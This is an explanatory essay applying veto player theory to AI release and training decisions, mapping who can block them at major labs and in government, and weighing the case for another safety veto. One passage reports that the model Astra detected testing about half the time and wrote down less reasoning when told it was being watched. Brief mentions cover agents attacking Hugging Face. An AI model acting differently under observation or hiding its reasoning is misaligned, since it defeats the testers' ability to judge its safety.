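# Veto players and the costs of adding safety vetoes to AI development

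## What a veto player is and what adding one does in theory

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo, which is the rule or state of affairs that continues if nobody agrees to change it. The term comes from political science, where scholars use it to compare governments. In the United States, an ordinary law needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override the president's veto. In Greece, an ordinary law needs only the agreement of the parliament.

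At companies that build advanced AI systems, the veto players include the people who must approve a training run or a release, and may include others in or around the company who can stop either. A common proposal for making AI development safer is to add another, such as a board committee, an outside auditor or a public agency, with a safety veto, meaning a binding power to stop a model's training or release on safety grounds. Supporters hope that it would stop a dangerous model that everyone else had approved. Critics expect it to delay harmless models, lead each reviewer to rely on the others to catch problems, and cause companies to lose the market to rivals who have no such body. Both sides assume that the new veto player would sometimes block something the existing ones approve. Veto player theory is largely about when that happens, and under quite ordinary conditions the new player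 never blocks anything the others would approve.

### The winset and what shrinks it

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) proposed comparing political systems by how easily they can change their policies, instead of by the paired categories then usual in his field (presidents against parliaments, one chamber against two, two parties against many). In his account, some veto players, such as presidents and legislative chambers, get their position from a constitution. Others get it from politics, such as a coalition party whose votes the government needs. A collective player, such as a chamber, agrees by majority vote.

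The theory treats policies as points in a space. Each player has an ideal point, the policy that player likes best, and prefers whichever of two policies is nearer to it. A circle centered on that point and passing through the status quo therefore contains every change the player would welcome. The winset is the area where all the veto players' circles overlap, and it contains every change that all of them prefer to the status quo. If the circles do not overlap, the status quo cannot change.

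Tsebelis uses the size of the winset, the set of proposals that could beat the status quo, as a proxy for policy stability, his term for the difficulty of moving far from the status quo. The larger the winset, the more vulnerable the status quo is. A small winset also contains only small changes, and if changing a rule takes time and trouble, people will not bother with small ones.

Three features of the veto players can shrink the winset. The most obvious is their number. A new player's circle can cut into the existing overlap but never extend it, so the new winset always lies within the old one. Tsebelis says only that the winset "does not increase" as players join, since it may well stay the same.

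Distance also matters: if one of two veto players takes a position further from the other's along the same straight line, the set of policies both prefer to the status quo shrinks or stays the same.

The last feature, cohesion, applies to collective players. A chamber that decides by majority has no single ideal point, because different majorities will accept different things. Tsebelis measures this spread with a concept from social choice theory called the yolk, which is the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the members into two halves. If the yolk has radius *r* and its centre lies at distance *d* from the status quo, then everything a majority could accept lies within *d* + 2*r* of that centre. A single person at the centre would accept only what lies within *d*, so a divided body can accept a wider range of changes than a united one. Tsebelis uses this to explain why President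 Clinton's ambitious health plan failed but small changes passed later. He argues that even the small changes would have been impossible if the House and Senate had each been a single person at the chamber's centre.

Tsebelis (2000) shows in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* that the effect of cohesion reverses under a supermajority rule. When a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, members with widely differing views rarely reach that threshold, and agreement among them makes change easier. This matters when drafting a safety committee's voting rule. A divided committee will approve more releases than its average member would like if it decides by simple majority, but the same divisions will block releases if approval takes four votes out of five.

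### Absorption

The number of veto players can be a very misleading measure of how hard it is to change policy. Suppose three players' ideal points lie on a line, with player 2's between those of players 1 and 3. Player 2 prefers any change that both 1 and 3 prefer to the status quo, so giving 2 a veto alters nothing. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". The same is true with any number of policy dimensions if the new player's ideal point lies inside the region enclosed by the others' ideal points.

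His proof is by contradiction. If a newcomer inside the region blocked something, there would be a proposal X that all the existing players prefer to the status quo and the newcomer does not. The line halfway between X and the status quo, at right angles to the segment joining them, would then have all the existing players on X's side and the newcomer on the other. But a straight line cannot separate a point from a group that surrounds it, so a newcomer inside the region cannot block a proposal that all the existing players prefer.

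France is the standard example. Its president can refuse to sign government ordinances, but this power has no effect on what passes when the president and the parliamentary majority come from the same camp. It mattered when the Socialist François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority and refused to sign, but only until the majority introduced the same measures as ordinary bills in parliament, which he could not veto.

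To count veto players usefully, an analyst first lists the bodies whose consent the formal rules require. If one of those bodies has a stable majority, the members of that majority replace it on the list. The analyst then removes every player absorbed by the others. Tsebelis (2002) warns in *Veto Players* that this last step may remove a large proportion of a country's formal veto players, and his empirical tests, mostly on legislation and budgets, try to account for this.

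### The advantage of making the proposal

The winset is the set of changes that could pass. Which of them does pass depends on the agenda setter, the player who makes the proposal that the others accept or reject. She proposes the change in the winset that she likes best. Tsebelis points out that her advantage shrinks as the winset shrinks, and that when no change is possible, it makes no difference who controls the agenda.

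The classic treatment, *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), predates the theory of veto players. It models an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget he can get and must put his proposal to a vote. Voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback budget set by law takes effect, and the official cannot influence that budget. He therefore proposes the largest budget that at least half of the voters prefer to the fallback.

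The official therefore gets more when the fall-back is worse. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that proposes to replace an old bridge. The more decrepit the old bridge, the more expensive a new one the voters will approve, although on an ordinary cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the old one's condition. They applied the same reasoning to zero-base budgeting, a reform then before Congress that would have made federal agencies justify their budgets from scratch every five years. Its sponsors meant to restrain the agencies, but Romer and Rosenthal suspected it could strengthen them, because no committee wants to be responsible for an essential programme losing all its funding.

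Their voters decide by majority, so none of them is a veto player and the official needs to please only half. With veto players he must please every one. The model also allows only one proposal and one vote, and assumes that the setter knows exactly what each voter wants. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, conceded that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, instead let the setter propose again and again, each time against whatever won the last vote. The setter ends up with their favourite outcome whatever the initial default was, even though the voters see it coming. This result is for a legislature. Someone with a true veto is better protected, because she can go on saying no and keep what she has.

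### Ten weeks of testing

A hypothetical company requires every new model to spend 10 weeks in safety testing before release. Management's ideal is 6 weeks and the board's is 7. Both must agree to any change, and management makes the proposals. Each accepts any rule closer to its ideal than the current one and, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model, any rule equally close.

Ten weeks is 4 weeks from management's ideal, so management accepts anything from 2 to 10. It is 3 weeks from the board's ideal, so the board accepts anything from 4 to 10. The winset, the range both accept, is 4 to 10. Management proposes 6, the board prefers that to 10, and the rule becomes 6 weeks.

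Now the company adds a safety committee whose consent a change also requires. What the committee achieves depends entirely on what it wants.

| Committee's ideal | Committee accepts | Winset with the committee | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No committee | – | 4 to 10 | 6 weeks |
| 6.5 weeks | 3 to 10 | 4 to 10 | 6 weeks |
| 7.5 weeks | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 | 6 weeks |
| 9 weeks | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 | 8 weeks |
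| 12 weeks | 10 to 14 | empty | stays at 10 |

If the committee's ideal is 6.5 weeks, it lies between those of management and the board, so the committee is "absorbed", meaning its veto doesn't change which outcomes are possible. If its ideal is 9 weeks, it would rather keep the current 10 weeks than go below 8, so 8 is the lowest management can get. If its ideal is 12 weeks, it rejects every cut while the other two reject every increase, so the rule stays at 10 weeks.

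In the 7.5-week row, the committee is stricter than the board, no other player absorbs it, and its veto shrinks the winset. The rule is still 6 weeks, because 6 remains in the smaller winset. In this company, a committee's veto changes the rule only if the committee wants more than 8 weeks.

The table follows from a simple formula. If the status quo is *q* weeks and every player wants fewer, a player whose ideal is *t* weeks accepts anything from 2*t* − *q* to *q*. The player whose ideal is closest to the status quo has the highest minimum, so in one dimension only that player's veto constrains the outcome. A company could abolish all the other vetoes without changing the result.

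A safety veto can therefore protect a strict rule, but it cannot tighten a lax one beyond what management chooses to offer. Suppose the old rule had been 2 weeks. Everybody wants more, and management, now the player closest to the status quo, accepts anything from 2 to 10. If management proposes 6, the committees that want 9 and 12 both agree, because refusing would leave them with 2.

The outcome changes if the committee has the right to propose. Starting from the same 2 weeks, a committee whose ideal is 9 weeks proposes 9, and management accepts because 9 is 3 weeks from its own ideal of 6, while 2 is 4 weeks from it. Tsebelis traces the point back to Livy, who wrote that Roman tribunes would never gain an equal share in government because they had only the right to protest by veto.

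As in the bridge example, the veto constrains management less when the status quo is further from the committee's ideal. With the old rule at 10 weeks, the committee, whose ideal is 9, would accept nothing below 8. If the old rule were 12 weeks, it would accept anything down to 6, and management would propose 6. Repeated proposals do not help management, because once the rule is 8 weeks, the committee accepts only 8 to 10 and would veto a further cut.

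The analysis so far assumes one dimension. Real rules have several, and each veto player can then remove a different part of the winset, so no single one need be decisive. Extra dimensions can also make agreement possible. Suppose that the company's rule also fixes how many outside testers see each model, currently 2, and that management and the board are content with that number. The committee that wants 12 weeks would like 6 testers. If one tester counts the same as one week and distances are measured in a straight line, a proposal of 9 weeks and 4 testers moves the rule closer to all three ideals. The squared distance falls from 16 to 13 for management, from 9 to 8 for the board and from 20 to 13 for the committee. The committee would therefore vote for a shorter test, although it blocked every cut when weeks were the only issue.

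### Two meanings of status-quo bias

People who object to extra vetoes often say that vetoes create a bias toward the status quo. The phrase can refer to two problems, which have different remedies.

In the structural sense, status quo bias comes from how many parties must consent to a change and how far apart their preferences are, so it can exist even when nobody likes the status quo. In the example, management wants 6 weeks, the strictest committee wants 12, and they are stuck at 10, which neither would have chosen. Tsebelis studies this kind of bias and declines to call it good or bad, since whether people want a system that can change quickly depends on whether they like the status quo. He thinks "default solution" would be a better term than "status quo", because what happens without agreement is sometimes worse than what came before. For AI releases, the default is usually that the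 model stays unreleased, though some arrangements make release the default.

In the psychological sense, status quo bias means that a person prefers an option because it is the existing one, and would have chosen differently if starting from scratch. A director who thinks about 7 weeks is right may still reject 6 because the company has always used 10. If she votes as if her ideal were 9, the rule cannot fall below 8. An outside observer cannot distinguish her vote from that of someone who really wants 9 weeks, so a rule that does not change is weak evidence of either kind of bias.

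Removing a veto player or changing the default can fix structural status quo bias. Psychological status quo bias is better addressed by asking people what rule they would write if none existed. The two also compound each other. The veto player closest to the status quo limits how far policy can move, so each added veto player raises the chance that someone unusually attached to the status quo will set that limit for everyone.

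### What carries over to companies

In a company, as in a parliament, the veto players are those whose refusal would actually stop a change, and the formal chart is only a starting point for identifying them. If the same four of seven directors always vote together, those four are the veto players and the other three are not. Tsebelis observes that a party in a coalition government is not a veto player on a measure it dislikes if it will not risk a government crisis over it. The same is true of a head of safety who could refuse to sign but would never do so if it meant losing her job.

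The power to override a veto can cancel it just as completely. *Veto Games* uses a simplified model that places members of Congress along a single line, and notes that in this model a veto that a simple majority can override is the same as no veto. A board's safety committee has this kind of veto if the full board can reverse its decisions by an ordinary vote. Reversing the committee might still embarrass the board, which the model leaves out.

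Companies differ from the American system in how veto players are appointed. An American president and Congress do not choose each other, so the distance between them can be wide. A parliament chooses its government, so Tsebelis treats the distance between the two as zero and the parliament as absorbed, provided that the government has a majority there. Companies are closer to the parliamentary case, because boards hire and dismiss chief executives, who may in turn hire and dismiss the people who run safety reviews. Whoever appoints a committee will tend to choose members who share their outlook. If management appoints it, its ideal will be near 6 weeks, and if the board does, near 7. Either way, the committee probably adds nothing, since management and the board already have vetoes. Someone stricter than the board would have to choose the members to get a committee whose ideal is 9 or 12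 weeks.

Management's power to dismiss committee members weakens a veto more than its power to appoint them. In one of Tsebelis's diagrams, a veto player can shift position without unblocking the status quo, but replacing that player with someone who holds a different position unblocks it at once. Presidents and legislative chambers are hard to replace between elections, but a committee may not be. If management can replace members who want 12 weeks with people who want 7, the rule goes back to 6 weeks.

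In practice, dismissing the committee hurts management, for example through bad press or resignations, and the amount of harm limits what the committee can hold out for. Suppose that removing the committee would hurt management as much as one extra week of testing. A committee with an ideal of 9 weeks could have insisted on 8 if its members had been secure. Now it can hold out for only 7, because at 8 management would rather dismiss the committee and have its own ideal of 6. The threat has this effect even if nobody is dismissed, as long as the members know they could be. Tsebelis writes that "institutions are like shells", meaning that what they produce depends on who occupies them, and in a company some of the occupants can sometimes remove others.

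The basic theory also leaves out time. Tsebelis sets aside the players' impatience, and admits that the framework therefore cannot account for the British House of Lords, which cannot veto most legislation but has killed bills by delaying them until an election. Similarly, a reviewer who can only delay a release for a month is not a veto player, but management may concede a lot to avoid the delay if a competitor is about to launch.

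The theory differs most from AI development in assuming that the players know what they want and what each proposal would bring, so that they disagree only because they want different things. A dispute over 6 weeks or 7 can be like that. A dispute over whether a particular model is safe to release usually is not, because nobody knows for certain, and two people with identical aims can read the same test results differently. A safety committee whose preferences the others absorb may therefore still stop a release that they would have passed. Its vetoes will sometimes prevent a harm that the others missed and sometimes block a release that would have been safe.

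## Who can already stop an AI release or training run

Whether another safety veto would change anything depends on who can already block a decision by refusing. These veto holders need to be counted separately for releases and training runs. A reviewer with a veto can block a release by withholding consent, but a training run that has started continues until someone intervenes, so a reviewer who wants to end it needs the power to stop it alone.

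### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The advisory group is not a veto player, because Altman can release the model over its objections.

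OpenAI's framework limits what Altman or his delegate may approve. If a model reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability, OpenAI may not deploy it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the company also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. But Altman or his delegate also judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, because OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations.

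The second veto player is a committee of directors. In December 2023, a month after the board briefly dismissed Altman, OpenAI announced that its board could hold back a model that management considered safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, now holds a similar power.

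The committee's power has had outside backing since October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, reviewed the change. California's agreed not to object if OpenAI met the terms of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Those terms require OpenAI to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its safety and security actions. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the committee and the company's board may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

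Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes. The terms are less clear about what the Foundation may change. OpenAI commits in the memorandum to keep the committee's power to halt releases, but the Foundation may also make "material changes" to the committee's authority without the attorney general's consent, as long as it notifies him in advance.

The memorandum mentions halting releases but not training runs. The approval right covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", which could include training, but the contract is not public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, complained that the company had never publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security". Outsiders therefore do not know whether the committee must approve a training run.

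OpenAI's account suggests that the company makes decisions about training and release internally. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass at each stage, from training to employee use to public release. It added that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which leaves open whether either body sees every decision. The company has paused its own training and held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but this does not show that anyone else could have forced it to.

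OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. A run would then stop by default unless the documentation was in order. This would add a veto player only if whoever checked the documentation could reject it and the executives who wanted the run could not overrule that decision.

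Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain points out that the existing text dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and does not mention the committee's power to halt releases.

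### Who sits on OpenAI's committee

Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) describes it as having four members, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command. When OpenAI reconstituted the committee in September 2024, the other two members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman stepped down from the committee that year.

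Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, making five members if none of the others has left. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act in line with human interests. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is a director of the nonprofit and only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

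The difference matters because, apart from Kolter, the committee's original members sat on both boards. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the committee's chair, did not serve on the company's board. Christiano is the second such director, after Kolter. California's version calls for a "current" director, which may mean someone who was already on the Foundation's board in October 2025.

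Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee. Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the capacity for one. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Kolter testified, however, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice.

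The Foundation also has a slower way to influence releases. It alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and those directors can replace the chief executive.

### Anthropic

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus for investors describes two groups with control over the company, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the seven co-founders. The Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and Stokel-Walker reports that it can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

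The founders hold those votes through a single special share. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder has one vote on how to use it, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority decides. Four founders who agree can therefore choose three of the seven directors, even if every public shareholder votes against them.

The trust's four appointees on the seven-member board can carry any ordinary vote if they agree. If one of them sides with the three directors the founders elected, the trust's other three appointees are outvoted. The trust's influence over a disputed release therefore depends on all four voting together.

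The trust itself has no stated power over releases. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Trustees who objected to a release would have to persuade their four directors to overrule management or replace the directors who refused, and the model might be released before they finished. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that a public benefit corporation's directors may consider the public interest but are not directly accountable to anyone who represents it. The company set up the trust to provide that accountability, which is a broader task than reviewing individual models.

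The prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Unless a release needs their consent, the committee's members are advisers, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

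The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dangerous capabilities, left deployment decisions to the chief executive and an internal official called the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board and the trust. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The 2024 rules are therefore evidence of how the company has worked, but they may not describe its current procedure.

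Management can stop a training run. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic chose to delay the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

The trustees choose their own successors, and Anthropic announced in 2026 that the trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. But the founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier said could help preserve the company's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. The founders also have a role in choosing directors beyond their votes. KSL reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the board's nominating committee.

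### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta make these decisions internally. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, an internal governance body must accept the safety argument for a model that reaches a listed danger level before its general release. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, senior leaders decide, and they must stop development of a model in the highest risk category until they can reduce the risk.

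Neither Meta nor Google has an equivalent of OpenAI's nonprofit or Anthropic's trust. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control most of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. A reviewer at either company could delay a release by refusing to approve it, but these shareholders could ultimately replace the reviewer.

### People whose cooperation a project needs

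The formal rules leave out people who can stop a project by refusing to work on it. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) applies Tsebelis's theory to military AI in the United States and counts three veto players: the government, the management of AI organisations and their employees. Few prominent American AI organisations worked on weapons that select and kill targets on their own. The government and some managers wanted to change this status quo, but a significant group of employees did not. Belfield suggests that the government and managers thought they were the only two veto players. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

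Employees had power because AI specialists were scarce, so companies could not easily replace them or continue with only a few staff. Belfield cites a small survey of British technology workers, in which 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. He expected this power to weaken as more people were trained, unless demand grew as fast.

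Belfield's argument fits training better than release. Developing a model takes many specialists, while releasing a finished one takes far fewer, so staff who object at that point have less work to withhold, though they can still threaten to leave. Employees do not vote as a body, but a small group can stop a project that needs nearly all of its specialists, as a minority can under a supermajority rule. They cannot stop it by refusing to work if the company can spare them. Belfield notes that other campaigns were less clearly successful, including those against technology companies' work for US immigration agencies.

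Investors have less formal power than one might expect from the amount they invest. At Anthropic, strategic business partners hold shares that carry no general vote, and public shareholders cannot outvote the founders. Investors can refuse to fund a company's next round, but this is a clumsy way to stop one model. But pressure from investors and a staff revolt helped bring Altman back four days after OpenAI's board dismissed him. Cloud companies could stop a training run by withholding computing power if the developer had no other supplier, though their contracts presumably limit when they can do this.

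### Governments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US federal agency, evaluates frontier models for capabilities that matter to national security. Developers take part voluntarily, so a company may decide to wait after a bad result but does not have to. Christiano is a senior adviser there, and the OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

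California can punish a developer but does not approve models in advance. Its law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan and penalises them for breaking it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI broke this law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, complained of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

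OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework and says it applies largely to models deployed outside the company, which would give California little power over training runs. The European Union's AI Act goes further than California's law, because the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model already on the market.

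InfoCom reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have also proposed shared limits on capability, which a company could exceed only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. They left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have. The proposal would create a new veto player only if it named someone outside the company who could reject its safeguards as inadequate.

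The table lists who could say no in late 2026.

| Who | What they can stop | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Nothing alone; it recommends | OpenAI's leadership |
| OpenAI's chief executive or his delegate | Releases and training runs | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Releases; its power over training is unclear | The Foundation's board |
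| Anthropic's chief executive | Releases and training runs | Anthropic's board |
| Anthropic's board | Either, if a majority acts in time | The trust chooses four directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nothing directly; it can replace four directors | The existing trustees |
| Google DeepMind's governance bodies | Release of models that reach a danger level | Google's management |
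| Meta's senior leaders | Releases and development | Mark Zuckerberg |
| Specialist staff | Work that cannot go on without them | Management hires them |
| Investors and cloud companies | Funding or computing power | Independent of the developer |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing; it tests models | US Department of Commerce |
| California's attorney general | Nothing in advance; he can seek penalties | California's voters |
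| European Commission | Continued sale in the EU | EU governments and the European Parliament |

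## Three views on adding another safety veto

People who argue about adding another safety veto often disagree about different things. Some want one because they do not trust AI companies to judge their own models. Others expect a veto to do more harm than good, either because they doubt the danger or because they think a rival would release whatever one company held back. Still others expect most new vetoes to have no effect, because whoever appoints the veto holder will choose someone who thinks like the people already in charge.

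Several of the people below were talking about slowing down or regulating AI rather than about veto players. Their reasons are still relevant to a safety veto, though some fit it better than others.

### The case for adding one

A company that releases a model collects the revenue, but if the model helps someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, most of the victims will have no connection to the company. Suppose a release would earn the company $1 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $500 billion. If the company is worth $50 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is $0.5 billion and the release looks profitable. The expected loss to everybody is $5 billion. Management could therefore make the wrong decision for the public even if it read every test result correctly.

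Some of these harms may also be permanent, whereas a company that wrongly holds back a safe model can release it a month later. Christiano (2026) gave this kind of reason in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, when he joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. He sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. He argues that once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, each improvement produces more and better automated researchers, which can then make further improvements. He thinks full automation could take several months to several years. He does not believe the industry, OpenAI included, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he hopes every frontier company will strengthen its safety oversight.

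Supporters of a new veto also argue that people who gain from a release should not be its only judges. According to NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* (November 2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, believes that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understand the risks but would rather have the money. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings had exposed the dangers of self-policing. Koch helps whistleblowers at AI companies, who are often the first people able to notice that a safety review has gone wrong.

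Helen Toner makes the argument without assuming bad motives. She was one of the four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and now runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In November 2026 she told The Verge's podcast Decoder that she would "of course" vote the same way again, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). Asked whether Altman was trustworthy, she replied that we are in a bad position if hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She therefore wants different structures, and more people with more perspectives involved.

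Requiring a second consent for releases is only one way to act on that advice. Toner told Fox News that there will be no one kill switch for AI, but that there are "different layers of places where you can put in emergency overrides". She added that these overrides can solve only part of the problem because some AI systems will run on computers outside American control.

The most detailed work on how to design such a body also uses the idea of layers. In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier examine how AI companies could set up an ethics board, meaning a group whose purpose is to promote ethical behaviour in the organisation. They care mainly about threats to the lives of large numbers of people, and much less about a company's own financial losses or reputation. They want an additional check partly because commercial pressure might tempt companies to cut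 corners. For example, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Schuett and his co-authors consider the decision to release a model one of the most important points for intervention, and conclude that "an additional attempt to steer such decisions in a good direction" seems desirable. Their reasoning is what safety engineers call defence in depth. If every barrier has holes, a second one with holes in different places will catch some of what the first lets through. An ethics board might be able to veto a release, or at least delay it, depending on its powers.

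The board would also have options between approving and refusing a release. It could require a company to offer a model only through its own servers, where the company can check who its customers are and cut off access, instead of publishing the model for anyone to download. It could also require a staged release, in which the company puts out a smaller version first and waits to see whether people misuse it, as OpenAI did with its early language model GPT-2. In veto player theory, these options give the company more proposals that a cautious board might accept.

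One reason to make the board's decisions binding is a case described in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), in which reviewers could only give their opinion. Researchers who tested OpenAI's Astra found that it could tell it was being tested around half the time, so it might have behaved well only because of the test. When they told the model that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. Rodriguez says the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. With a veto, the testers could have stopped the release because of that uncertainty. Meta's Oversight Board is a precedent for binding outside review of a technology company, since Meta is bound by its decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram.

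A binding veto also makes a company's promises more believable. A company can rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. If the change had needed the consent of someone who wanted to keep the pledge, the pledge would have survived. Christiano asks the rest of the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and outsiders can more easily rely on a promise that the company cannot withdraw alone.

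In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) want the law to supply part of this commitment. The two law professors studied OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and proposed amending corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. They call the unusual structures these companies invented "conflict-laden", and ask whether companies that write public goals into their structure neglect ordinary good governance. A legal requirement would keep a company from abolishing the committee when it became inconvenient, but the committee would hold a safety veto only if a release needed its consent.

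Fan and Nguyen also note that venture capital firms that invest in a start-up usually insist on board seats, and that their shares often let them veto important corporate decisions. The people who would suffer from a dangerous model have no comparable protection. Supporters of a safety veto can therefore argue that it extends a normal business practice to people who have more at stake than money.

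### The case that the costs exceed the benefits

Opponents of another veto include people who think the dangers of AI are mostly imaginary and people who fear them as much as Christiano does. Both groups doubt that a new veto at one company would be worth its drawbacks, but they would support very different policies instead.

Jensen Huang, who ran the chip maker Nvidia until November 2026, is among those who think the risks are overstated. In September he called warnings that AI could drive humans to extinction "doomsday narratives", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, agreed that some caution was warranted but said the warnings were "becoming a panic". President Trump called the worry that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax" and pointed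 to the economic benefits of the AI boom.

The invented release above, in which the company gained $1 billion and the public's expected loss was $5 billion, left out the benefits to customers. If customers gain $6 billion more from the model than they pay for it, the release is worth $2 billion overall, and a veto holder who blocks it to protect the public makes the public poorer. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is one in a million instead of one in a hundred will see almost no expected loss to weigh against these gains.

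Toner wants more checks on AI companies, but she has made one of this group's better arguments. She told Decoder that some people in AI safety who call certain capabilities too dangerous to spread underestimate society's ability to adapt. She pointed out that hundreds of thousands of people in the United States have the training to make biological weapons, yet there have not been many attacks. She attributed this partly to the scarcity of the knowledge and partly to the difficulty of getting materials and DNA. If other barriers like these hold, a model that passes on dangerous knowledge adds less risk than its test results suggest, and a reviewer who looks only at the model will be too strict.

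Others in this group argue that restrictions on American AI research could let China overtake the United States, and that an American veto would do nothing to restrain Chinese companies. Martindale (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that the Chinese authorities had also dismissed American AI executives' fears, which suggests that China may not hold back on its own. Toner rejects the conclusion. She does not propose to trust China, but warns against companies saying that a technology is incredibly dangerous and then that "we have to go ahead with this incredibly risky activity" because China otherwise will.

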